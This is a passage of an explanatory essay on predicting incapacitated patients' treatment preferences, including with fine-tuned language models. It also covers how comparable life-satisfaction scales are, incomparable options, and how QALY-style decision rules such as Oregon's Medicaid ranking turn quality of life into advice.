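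Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this approach into a formal proposal, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe it in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and relevant experiences, as well as the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics is to accept a treatment.

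Take the dialysis patient, and suppose that she is now unconscious. A simple model could give her a score and convert it with the logistic function that METHAD also uses. With invented figures, everyone starts at 0.8. Being over 75 subtracts 0.6, having watched a relative on dialysis subtracts 0.7, and going to church regularly adds 0.2. Her score is −0.3, so:

probability of accepting dialysis = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.3) = 0.43

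If the model is accurate, about 43 in 100 people with these characteristics would accept dialysis. Doctors who withheld it from all 100 would go against the wishes of those 43.

Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use such a number. It could inform a discussion between doctors and relatives, serve as a weak default that a relative may reject, or serve as a strong default that decides the treatment unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. A strong default seems hard to defend when the number is 43%, but easier when it is 3%.

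### A language model of one patient

Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. Developers would start with a general language model, which produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or part of a word is likely to come next. They would then fine-tune it, or train it further, on one person's emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers, so that it was more likely to produce text like hers. If she lost the capacity to make decisions, her doctors could describe her illness to the model and ask whether she would accept dialysis.

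Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) state in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of this design. They cite two related studies to argue that the design could work.

A team that included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the personalised design, built a preference predictor with other machine-learning methods that reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. The developers describe this as at least as good as typical figures for relatives, but those figures come from other studies with different patients and questions. Earp and colleagues don't report how often the more common answer would have been right, so it is unclear, as with the relatives' scores, whether 70.6% is better than always guessing that answer.

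The second study used language models to imitate 1,052 people, each of whom had given a two-hour interview about their life. The models' answers to a general social survey matched the people's own answers about 85% as often as the people matched themselves two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives manage. But this 85% is a share of people's own consistency. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models matched 0.85 × 80% = 68% of them, the same figure as in the review of relatives. (The questions were different, so this doesn't show that the two are equally good.)

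Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the researchers in the second study put each interview transcript directly into the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. She doubts that fine-tuning would be as accurate, and thinks years of messages would be too long for a prompt. Length may stop being a problem, because newer models accept longer prompts and a program could search the messages for relevant passages first.

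### Why a choice is not a judgement of quality of life

Both kinds of predictor forecast which treatment a patient would choose, but a rule that multiplies years by quality requires her judgement of how good her life would be. The two can differ. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may think her life is excellent, and a patient who could live contentedly on dialysis may refuse it so that her daughter doesn't have to drive her to treatment.

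Mistaken beliefs can also make a person's choice differ from the option that would give her more QALYs. Georgia Outlaw refused dialysis partly because she thought it wouldn't lengthen her life. If that was her reasoning, we can infer from her refusal only that she rated life on dialysis below life without it. In the invented example, where life without dialysis has a utility of 0.90, she could have rated life on dialysis at 0.85 or at 0.20. The break-even point of 0.5625 lies between these ratings, so we can't infer from her refusal whether dialysis would give her more QALYs.

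An accurate prediction of her informed choice would make that calculation unnecessary when advising her, since the choice already weighs length of life against quality. But the prediction would be of little use for ranking her against another patient, because it doesn't show how much she would gain.

Earp and colleagues say that the predictor shouldn't always forecast the choice a patient would actually make. They would want the model to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values if she had refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles. This aim is sensible, but tests that compare predictions with people's stated choices would count that answer as a mistake.

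Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) used a Danish government survey of about 19,000 people to predict whether each person was satisfied with life as a whole. They selected the 27 most useful questions out of 243, and their best model was right 93.8% of the time.

Most respondents were probably satisfied, so a model that called everyone satisfied might be nearly as accurate without finding any dissatisfied people. Khan and colleagues therefore also report a macro F1 score. An F1 score combines how many people in a group the model finds with how often it is right when it puts someone in that group. The macro version averages the two groups' scores, and here it was 73%. Given the overall accuracy, the satisfied group must have scored about 97% and the dissatisfied group about 49%, so a decision system that relied on this model would often treat dissatisfied people as satisfied.

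The respondents had also answered the 27 questions themselves. For an unconscious patient, someone would have to find those answers in old records or guess them.

### Other people's data and the patient's reasons

Critics object that the survey-based predictor bases one person's treatment on what other people want. The dialysis patient may go to church for the choir and have no religious view about medicine. They argue that respecting her means acting on reasons she would recognise as her own, so even a correct prediction isn't enough.

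The personalised version is meant to answer this, but Starke and Jox argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that it doesn't. The model could reproduce common views from its general training data in the patient's favourite phrases. It might also give opposite answers depending on how someone words the question, and no hospital would rely on a relative who did that. Starke and Jox also argue that respecting a person's autonomy requires another person, who can understand her reasons and bear responsibility for the decision.

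Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment, even if nobody knows why he would or wouldn't. They also point out that people's answers depend on wording too, and that developers can test and combine many versions of a question. A language model could also cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote to a man whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said that he himself would never want to be kept alive in that state.

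An email like that would be valuable if it exists and a relative can read it. To check whether it influenced the prediction, developers could retrain the model without the email and see whether the answer changes.

The argument about responsibility is weaker if a relative still makes the decision and treats the prediction as one piece of evidence. Starke and Jox doubt that relatives would feel free to disagree with a model known to be more accurate than they are. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to see the prediction unless the patient had wanted it used. This choice protects families from pressure but also lets them avoid evidence that they may be wrong.

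### Old messages and a new illness

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If a patient's messages state what she would want, her family can read them. If they don't, the model has to rely on patterns from its general training, which makes it in effect a survey-based predictor. It is worse than an openly survey-based one, because the family can't tell whether the answer came from the patient's messages.

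In one example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For years she belonged to a church that opposed withdrawing life support, and often repeated its teaching. More recently, she told a close friend about her doubts but hid them from her family. Fine-tuning a model on her messages would tend to make it reproduce the view she expressed most often. A friend who read the messages would notice which were recent and with whom Alice had been frank.

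Marchegiani instead proposes a "patient preference retriever", a program that searches the patient's messages and shows the patient's family relevant quotations for and against treatment, with dates and sources. She describes how to build it but reports no test of it. The program would expose more private information than a one-line prediction, including things that friends wrote to the patient in confidence.

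Her dilemma leaves out the cases between a clear statement and no evidence at all. A patient may never have mentioned dialysis but have written hundreds of messages about hating hospitals, loving her garden and wanting to see her granddaughter grow up. No single message shows whether she would want dialysis. A statistical model might combine them better than a tired relative could, but nobody has tested the design.

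The retriever would also have to rely on guesses. In Marchegiani's sample output, the evidence that Alice would want treatment includes her remark that her faith is a big part of who she is, and the evidence that she would not includes her registration as an organ donor. Neither is about life support. Sorting them this way requires assumptions about what religious people and organ donors usually want, which is the kind of inference Marchegiani criticises. But a family can see the quotation and reject the inference, and I can't think of an equally simple check on a fine-tuned model.

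### Which facts the model may use

*Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin, 2019) discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old black man with throat cancer that has spread to his brain. He can't communicate and has no family or friends. One of his doctors cites a finding that black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether Mr T would therefore want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy (an opening in the neck to breathe through).

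Sharadin thinks developers should leave out some information even if it improves the predictions. Suppose victims of domestic abuse more often refuse pain relief because they have come to believe they deserve to suffer. A model that learned this pattern would recommend leaving them in pain. Or suppose basketball fans and football fans want different care when they are dying. Most people would accept their religion influencing such a decision, but not their taste in sport.

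He also asks how much weight each fact should get, and doubts that any data could settle whether religion should count for more than ethnicity. If the aim is accuracy, this worry seems overstated, because a regression can find the weights that best fit the survey answers. The harder problem is that several models may fit the answers about equally well but give different probabilities that Mr T would want the tube, such as 70% and 40%.

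Sharadin would give equal weight to all the reasonable models, treating each prediction as independent evidence. The simple average here is 55%, from which the doctors would rightly conclude that they don't know the answer. But two models fitted to the same survey are not independent, because they share its errors. If ten such models all gave 70%, that would be much weaker evidence than the same result from ten separate surveys.

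Fine-tuning makes it harder to control which facts the model uses. A developer can delete a question about sport from a survey, but a patient's messages mix her faith, her favourite team and her opinion of herself.

### Prediction is not consent

Funer and Hempeler object that even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice isn't a decision by the patient. A patient who writes an advance directive exercises her right to decide as well as leaving evidence of her preferences, much as someone who signs a contract commits to its terms as well as showing that she likes them. They would therefore put more effort into helping people plan their care while they still can.

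Earp and colleagues accept that a directive has more authority, but they intend the predictor for patients who left no usable directive. They note that decades of campaigns have had limited success in getting people to write directives, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes patients more likely to get care that fits their goals. The two sides disagree here mostly about where to spend money.

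A patient can also consent to the method itself. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 patients in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if they lost capacity and 15.2% would not. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a relative were in favour. Some participants feared that hospitals would use predictors to limit expensive treatment. A general survey doesn't establish any one patient's consent, but a hospital could ask each patient the same question on admission and record her answer.

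Earp and colleagues also discuss having the model draft an advance directive, which the patient corrects and signs while she is well. This would make the prediction her own decision, provided she really considers it. Patients might sign a plausible draft without much thought, just as about half the respondents to the early online preference survey left its middle preset value unchanged.

### Predicting what viewers would say

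Online platforms already predict people's answers on a large scale. Clicks and viewing time show what people choose, but people often watch things they later regret. Facebook has asked samples of its users whether posts were worth their time. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, described a similar method in a 2021 company post. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their viewing time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. It then trains a model on these ratings to predict how other viewers would have answered, and checks the predictions against ratings held back from training.

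This method predicts a judgement, so it is closer to measuring quality of life than the medical predictors are. But the judgement is narrow. A viewer may enjoy every video she watches and still think she spends too many evenings watching them.

The check on held-back answers can miss a bias in the model, because those answers also come only from people who respond to surveys. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 viewers like a video and 400 don't, and that 4% of the first group and 2% of the second answer the survey. The platform receives 24 good ratings and 8 bad ones, so 75% of the answers are good although only 60% of viewers liked the video. The held-back answers will also be about 75% good, so the model will pass the check. Weighting the answers by age or country fixes this only if those traits explain who responds. To find out whether they do, a platform could pay a random sample of viewers enough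 that nearly all of them answer.

The predictions also affect which answers the platform collects next. Suppose 70% of viewers would rate each of two videos highly, but the model predicts 60% for one and 75% for the other. If the platform recommends only the second, new ratings will gradually bring its prediction down to 70%. The first video gets no new ratings, so its prediction stays at 60%. Showing every video to a small random group would correct both predictions, but the platform would sometimes recommend videos that people dislike.

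If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts the patient would refuse it, and she dies, nobody will learn whether the prediction was wrong. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing the capacity to make decisions. Researchers would make predictions from earlier records, compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing that capacity, and question those who recover a second time. Illness may have changed some of their minds by then, so a mismatch after recovery wouldn't prove the prediction had been wrong at the time.

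## What a single scale assumes about people and values

Adding up quality-of-life scores assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 8 to 9, and that one person's 7 is equal to another's. It also assumes that everything good in a life fits on one scale. Much of the debate about these assumptions concerns life satisfaction, which covers a person's whole life, including health. The usual question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

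### Stretching the scale

Suppose three people in one village all answer 5, while three in another answer 2, 4 and 8. The first village has the higher average if the ten steps are equal, but the answers only give an order. If the upper steps are larger than the lower ones, we might square each answer, as we did with the utilities in the first section, and divide by 10 so that the scale still ends at 10.

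| Village | Answers | Average | Stretched answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 2, 4, 8 | 4.7 | 0.4, 1.6, 6.4 | 2.8 |

The second village is now happier on average. Stretching the scale can't always reverse a ranking like this. If one group has at least as large a share of people above every point on the scale as the other, its average stays at least as high however we space the steps.

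Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that the problem is widespread in happiness research. They studied questions with a few ordered answers, such as "very", "pretty" and "not too happy". Researchers often assume that hidden happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and then compare the averages of the curves. Bond and Lang showed that stretching the scale can reverse which group has the higher average unless both curves have exactly the same spread.

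Suppose one group's curve has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other's has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If true happiness is e raised to the power of the hidden score, a group's average happiness is:

average = e^(average score + (standard deviation)² ÷ 2)

The first group then averages 2.72 and the second 3.08, because the stretch favours the group with more people at the very top. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with stretches they considered plausible.

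One reply is to compare medians. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that no stretch changes which group has the higher median. The middle answers in the two villages are 5 and 4, and the first village stays ahead after stretching. But medians are little use to a rule that adds up benefits, because they can stay the same when someone becomes worse off. If the person at 2 fell to 0, the second village's median would still be 4.

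Another reply is that some ways of stretching the scale are much more believable than others. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* argues that there are good reasons to reject the assumptions behind Bond and Lang's reversals. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close the scale's steps are to equal, since small departures may make no practical difference.

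### How uneven the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tried to find out. They asked 1,127 people in the UK and the US the life satisfaction question, then had them arrange the eleven answers along a line so that the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. Each person's arrangement received an unevenness score:

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest standard deviation possible

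A score of 0 means equal steps, and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal. The average score was 0.17 after corrections for careless answers. Other methods mostly gave scores between 0.12 and 0.17. In one of them, people rated their height from 0 to 10, and Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the ratings with the respondents' actual heights.

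The squaring in the village example has an unevenness of 0.19, only slightly more than the average respondent's scale. Because the two villages' averages are so close, a stretch designed to reverse their order could do so with an unevenness of just 0.04.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in 73 economics papers, which contained over 28,000 estimates. Stretching the scale unevenly could reverse the direction of about 60% of them. When they allowed only stretches about as uneven as the average respondent's, the share fell to 25%. Among the statistically significant results that the papers discussed, it was close to zero. Bond and Lang are therefore right that stretching the scale can reverse findings about which group is happier, but few people seem to use the scale unevenly enough to overturn a well-supported one.

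The size of an effect is much less certain. In a US survey of 1.2 million people, unemployment lowered life evaluation 1.65 times as much as a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income raised it. Someone with the median income of $54,000 who lost her job would need another $226,000 a year to make up for it. If we allow an unevenness of 0.20, that figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000.

The advice about dialysis also depends on the sizes of the differences between ratings. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the unevenness in how people use the scale mostly differed from person to person, so some of it should cancel out in a large group, but not in advice to one patient.

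### What people do after a low rating

If people's satisfaction ratings meant nothing, they shouldn't predict behaviour. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested this with surveys that followed about 700,000 people in Germany, the UK and Australia. It compared how satisfied people said they were with their home, partner, job and health with whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year.

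In 9 of 12 comparisons, one satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. Many of the margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the set of facts 8.9%. The rating did worst on hospital stays, which it predicted less well than the facts did in two of the three countries.

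The chance of leaving also fell by a fairly similar amount with each extra point of satisfaction. Kaiser and Oswald take this as a sign that people choose their numbers systematically. But it doesn't prove that the steps between points are equal, because the chance of leaving a job may not rise evenly with unhappiness. Someone might put up with growing misery for years and then quit over the last small increase. If people also used the scale unevenly, the two kinds of unevenness could cancel out and produce a straight line.

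### Equal steps in satisfaction, unequal steps in value

People may not care equally about every point, even if each stands for the same amount of satisfaction. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 people in the UK. Participants read about five imaginary people. The best off loved her job, saw a lot of her family and played sport almost every day, while the worst off couldn't work, was always lonely and often struggled to pay the bills. The median ratings of the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

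Participants then faced a series of standard gambles. For instance, they chose between a life rated 6 for certain and a treatment that would lead to either an 8 or a 4. The typical participant refused the treatment when the chance of the worse life was 1 in 2 but accepted it when the chance was 1 in 5. Cooper and colleagues took a point between those odds and calculated that a two-point loss counted 2.2 times as much as a two-point gain. Those odds are far apart, so the true ratio could be anywhere between 1 and 4. If the ratio were 2.2 at every two-point step, going from 2 to 4 would be worth nearly five times as much as going from 6 to 8.

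79% of participants were averse to personal risk. When they chose as policymakers between equal and unequal outcomes for a population, 87% were averse to inequality. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45, but Cooper and colleagues calculated that participants would consider the present spread only as good as everyone having the same level of between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on the method. Correcting for people's tendency to overrate small risks brought these figures closer to the average.

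A hedonist could reply that a point of satisfaction is worth the same anywhere on the scale, and that caution about gambles shows only how people feel about risk. The standard gamble raises the same dispute. But anyone who adds up ratings sides with the hedonist, perhaps without noticing.

Some economists add up life satisfaction over time. The WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, multiplies years of life by life satisfaction. Suppose the dialysis patient expects to rate her life 6 for four years with dialysis or 9 for two and a half years without it. The total is 24 with dialysis and 22.5 without it. But this calculation treats a life rated 0 as no better than death. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants considered death about as bad as a life rated 2. If we subtract 2 from each rating, the total is 16 with dialysis and 17.5 without it, so the better option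 changes. However, participants in Cooper and colleagues' own study were very reluctant to risk death even from a life rated 2, so research hasn't established which rating is equivalent to death.

### When two people both answer 7

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by average life satisfaction, and Finland came first in 2023 with 7.8 out of 10. *A Happy Probability* notes that the ranking assumes a 10 means the same to a Finn as to an American.

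*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) checks such assumptions with calibration questions. These should have the same correct answer for everyone, so if two people answer one differently, they probably use the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues estimate where each person centres her answers and how widely she spreads them, and use these estimates to adjust her other ratings.

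Suppose most people rate two calibration items 4 and 8. Ana rates them 5 and 7, so her answers have the usual centre, 6, but only half the usual spread. Bea rates them 5 and 9, so her answers have the usual spread, but their centre is 7. Both then rate their own lives 7.

corrected rating = 6 + (rating − her centre) ÷ her spread

Ana's corrected rating is 6 + (7 − 6) ÷ 0.5 = 8, and Bea's is 6 + (7 − 7) ÷ 1 = 6. A rule that gives a scarce treatment to whoever is worse off should therefore give it to Bea, even though she and Ana originally gave the same answer.

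The correction works only if people use the scale the same way for their own lives as for the calibration items. The items also need careful design, because people may rate them differently for reasons other than scale use. If Ana and Bea rated a description of a person with a dull job and many friends, they might disagree because they value work differently, and the formula would treat that as a difference in how they use the scale.

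In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use that were related to demographic characteristics, so these differences may not average out when researchers compare groups. Bond and Lang's tests also rejected the assumption that different groups report their happiness in the same way. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that demographics explained very little of how unevenly people space the steps of a scale, but their measure does not capture where people centre their answers.

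### A standard that moves

The same person can also use the scale differently at different times. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical person who rates her life 8 out of 10 and then learns from an experience how much better life could be. Her life is no worse, but she now thinks of it as an 8 out of 50. If the survey scale still stops at 10, her rating will fall.

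Researchers call this response shift. In 1999, the psychologists Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three forms of it: changes in a person's standards, in her priorities, and in her understanding of quality of life. Only the change in standards resembles a fault in the measuring instrument. If a patient on dialysis comes to care more about her family and less about travel, her new rating may accurately reflect what she now values. Whether a rule should use her old values or her new ones is then an ethical question, much like the one about adaptation to disability.

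If people's standards for rating their lives change during treatment, their ratings can hide a large benefit. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives a hypothetical example in which therapy raises people's ratings from 5 to 5.5, but they later say their earlier 5 was really a 3. The gain is then 2.5 points, five times the recorded one. Memory is a poor check, though, because people who are grateful for a treatment may remember their earlier lives as worse than they were. It would be better to ask the same calibration questions before and after treatment. If a patient rates an unchanged item differently the second time, her standard has probably changed.

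### Comparing welfare between people

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, their scores might not show who is more satisfied. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another from the same thing. Each of us knows our own feelings directly but can only infer other people's from what they say and do.

People's choices alone don't determine how one person's utilities compare with another's. In expected utility theory, we can double all of one person's utilities without changing any choice the theory predicts for her. But if a hospital adds her utilities to someone else's, doubling hers gives her twice the influence on the total.

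The utility scale used for QALYs partly solves this problem by setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone. Comparing Ana's and Bea's answers no longer requires them to mean the same thing by 7. If each gives dialysis a utility of 0.60 in the time trade-off, we know that each would exchange ten years on dialysis for six in full health.

We still don't know whether a healthy year is equally good for Ana and Bea. Ana may be lonely even when she is well, while Bea has work and friends she loves. A cure that takes each from 0.60 to 1 counts as a gain of 0.40 for both, however much it improves each life. One can defend this as fair, since a health service arguably shouldn't favour people who have more to enjoy. But counting people equally is then a moral decision, and we can't infer from the scores that their gains are equal.

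Fixing the scale at different points would also change the results. In the online pilot described earlier, people's utilities for the worst EQ-5D state ranged from 0.7 to −3.2. If we took these utilities at face value, curing someone in that state would count as 0.3 by one person's values and 4.2 by another's, or 14 times as much. If the scale ran from the worst state to full health instead, the cure would count as 1 for both. Cooper and colleagues instead adjust each person's utilities so that they vary equally across the UK's distribution of life satisfaction, which they describe as giving everyone equal voting power. We can't determine which method is correct from the participants' answers.

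Comparisons between people still have some meaning. People have similar bodies and react to injury in similar ways, so a nurse can see that a patient with a broken hip is suffering more than one with a bruise. The link between ratings and later behaviour that Kaiser and Oswald found in all three countries would also be surprising if everyone's numbers meant something different. This sort of evidence supports rough comparisons, but it can't show that a patient at 0.65 is better off than one at 0.60, which is the kind of difference that decides a ranking.

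### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

To compare actions, a program has to combine different goods in one number. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, give the example of a child-care robot that must weigh the pleasure of play against that of eating a sweet, and both against health and education. They object that programmers usually combine such values with "arbitrary coefficients". Asking people for their weights, as earlier sections described, may not fully answer this objection, because a well-known argument in philosophy suggests that for some choices no weight is correct.

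Suppose the dialysis patient has thought hard about living four years with dialysis or two and a half without it. Dialysis gives her more time with her granddaughter, while going without it lets her spend her remaining time at home and free of the machine. She doesn't think either option is better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one should make it the better option. But if dialysis gave her one more month, she still wouldn't think it was better, though she would if it gave her five years. The original options therefore can't have been equally good.

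This is the small-improvement argument, and the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both defended versions of it. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with options that are easy to compare. For example, dialysis that adds only one day of life is clearly worse than none. If we increase the life gained one day at a time, it seems odd that one extra day could make the two options incomparable. Critics answer that the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap.

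The main objection to the small-improvement argument is that the patient may not know which option is better. Chang's reply works best for simple experiences. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea has little left to learn about them, but may still think that neither is better and that they are not equal. A patient who has never had dialysis has much to learn about it, and a trial period might settle the question for her. If she is still undecided after months of treatment, ignorance is a less convincing explanation.

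Other philosophers, notably John Broome, think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, with no sharp boundary. This makes little practical difference to a decision rule, because it still has no precise number to use.

Chang has applied her view to AI design. She argues that developers usually assume one of two options must be better unless they are equal, so their systems settle hard choices that they should identify as hard. She thinks systems should hand those choices to people. On her account, a person whose options are on a par can commit to one and so give herself a reason to choose it. If software picks dialysis because it scores 2.26 against 2.25, the patient may never learn that she had such a choice.

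### A set of utilities instead of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed in their utility theory that people can rank every pair of options, a property called completeness. Robert Aumann dropped this assumption in 1962. He showed that, with the other assumptions suitably adapted, there is still a utility function that gives a higher number to whichever option a person prefers. But an option can also have a higher number without the person preferring it. Many different functions may then fit the same preferences, and no single one describes them fully.

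Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of functions can describe them fully, under fairly mild conditions:

A is at least as good as B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B.

If some functions favour A and others favour B, the two options stay unranked.

Suppose any utility from 0.50 to 0.65 is acceptable for the patient's life on dialysis, while her time without dialysis is still worth 2.25 QALYs.

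| Time on dialysis | QALYs at 0.50 | QALYs at 0.65 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 years | 1.70 | 2.21 | No dialysis is better |
| 4 years | 2.00 | 2.60 | Unranked |
| 4 years and 1 month | 2.04 | 2.65 | Unranked |
| 4.6 years | 2.30 | 2.99 | Dialysis is better |

As in the small-improvement argument, the extra month improves the dialysis option without making it better than no dialysis. The options stay unranked until dialysis adds enough time to be better at every utility in the range, which happens above 4.5 years. Below about 3.46 years, it is worse at every utility.

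Unlike a margin of error, this range wouldn't narrow with more questions. A program can tell the two apart by offering small improvements. If the patient has a precise utility at the break-even point, an extra month should be enough to make her choose dialysis. If she still has no preference when offered one extra month and then two, a range probably describes her better. Fatigue could produce the same answers, so the program should ask again on another day.

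A program also needs to keep together the utilities that come from the same view of the future. Suppose the patient has two views of hers. On a gloomy view, dialysis has a utility of 0.50 and life without it 0.78. On a hopeful view, they are 0.65 and 0.95. Dialysis has the higher total on both views, by 2.00 to 1.95 and by 2.60 to 2.38. If the program stored only the range for each option, the totals would overlap and it would wrongly report that it couldn't rank them.

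Critics object that someone with incomplete preferences can end up worse off through a series of acceptable choices. The patient might turn down four years and a month on dialysis in favour of no dialysis, then change her mind and accept four years on dialysis. Neither step goes against her preferences, but she has lost a month. Defenders answer that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Software can keep track of those options for her.

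Valuation surveys could hide this kind of indecision, because a time trade-off ends with a single number. A respondent with a range in mind has to pick one point in it and may pick a different one two weeks later. This could be another reason the personal utility functions in the German retest were so unstable. Cooper and colleagues included a "can't choose" button, and 17% of their participants left at least one gamble undecided. Some of those people said they lacked context, found it hard to decide for others, or disliked choices involving death, so incomparable values are only one possible explanation.

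### Numbers without their context

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a different worry about numbers, which applies even when people can rank everything. Drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, he argues that institutions design data for strangers to use far away, so they remove whatever only a person on the spot would understand. A hospital might record Roger, the patient with Parkinson's disease, as a 0.2 in its database. An insurer could compare that figure with a million others, but couldn't learn from it which staff he liked or whether his family visited.

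Nguyen accepts that this loss also makes data useful, because it lets an agency average the scores of a million people whose life stories it couldn't combine. Problems arise when people forget what the scores left out.

He also warns of what he calls value capture, in which people start with rich and rather vague values, encounter a simple score, and gradually adopt the score as their goal. Someone who starts walking for health and pleasure may end up pacing the kitchen at night to reach 10,000 steps. A patient whose clinic charts her EQ-5D score every month might likewise skip choir practice to rest her legs, because the questionnaire covers walking but not singing. A clinic could test for this by showing the chart to a random half of its patients and checking whether their priorities come to differ from those of the other half.

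The usual reply is that doctors and health services have to make these decisions anyway. A surgeon who relies on the eyeball test has also weighed the patient's quality of life, but nobody can check her estimate. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that technical details often hide the values built into decision systems. It sets out six questions that designers should answer openly, including how to measure the benefit to the people affected and how far to pursue fairness when it conflicts with the decision maker's own goals. Auditors can then examine the answers.

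This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to go back to unrecorded judgement. A relative who sees that the hospital has put Roger's quality of life at 0.2 can say that the score is wrong and explain why. It is a weaker reply to Nguyen, because everyone can start to aim for a score they can see. Hertweck and colleagues concede that defining a goal for such a system drastically simplifies what people care about.

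Openness doesn't require a single number either. A hospital could record that a patient's utility for dialysis is between 0.50 and 0.65, along with the date, the task used to measure it and a few sentences in her own words. The record would take longer to read, and a program couldn't always use it to rank her options. But her doctor would know that the choice was not yet settled, and roughly what to discuss with her.

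## How decision rules use the number

Even when a program has a good estimate of the dialysis patient's quality of life, its advice depends on the rule that uses the estimate. Two rules that seem sensible can lead to opposite advice for her from the same answers.

### Four rules for one patient

The first section gave the patient four years on dialysis at a utility of 0.60, or two and a half years without it at 0.90. Four kinds of rule could use these invented figures:

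- Multiplication: score = years × utility
- Weighted sum: score = 0.5 × (years ÷ 4) + 0.5 × utility
- Minimum threshold: choose the longest life among the options with a utility of at least 0.50
- Omission: score = years

| Rule | Dialysis | No dialysis | Utility at which dialysis stops being the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2.40 | 2.25 | 0.5625 |
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.525 |
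| Minimum threshold | Passes, 4 years | Passes, 2.5 years | 0.50 |
| Omission | 4 | 2.5 | None |

All four rules recommend dialysis at a rating of 0.60. If she lowers her rating to 0.54, only multiplication recommends against it. At 0.51 the weighted sum does too, and at 0.45 so does the threshold rule. The rule that omits quality recommends dialysis even if she thinks life on it would be worse than death.

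When a rule multiplies quality by time, quality counts in proportion to how long it lasts. Lowering the utility of dialysis by 0.10 removes 0.40 QALYs over four years and 0.025 over three months. In the weighted sum, the same change lowers the score by 0.05 points in both cases, so the loss of quality counts the same however long it lasts. METHAD's nodes also add weighted inputs, so they have the same problem unless the program combines time and quality beforehand.

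A weighted sum also depends on how the designer scales the years. If she divides them by ten instead of four, perhaps because other patients may live that long, dialysis scores 0.50 and no dialysis scores 0.575. The break-even utility rises from 0.525 to 0.75, even though the weights are still nominally equal. Swing weighting, described earlier, avoids this problem.

A threshold rule is attractive when the scores are rough, because it uses only whether the patient's score is above or below 0.50. But it ignores how much quality of life she would give up to live longer. If her score on dialysis would be 0.51, the rule still selects dialysis over a shorter life at 0.90.

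### Splints ahead of appendectomies

Oregon tried to rank nearly all of medicine with a multiplying rule. In the late 1980s, the state wanted Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to cover everyone below the federal poverty line. To afford this, it planned to rank treatments, each paired with the condition it treats, and pay only for the pairs above a cutoff.

The standard rule for such a list, according to Hadorn, in *Oregon Priority Setting Process*, is to divide the cost of each service by the health benefit expected from it. Funding services in that order produces the most health for a given budget. Oregon's draft of 1990 used this version:

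priority score = cost ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

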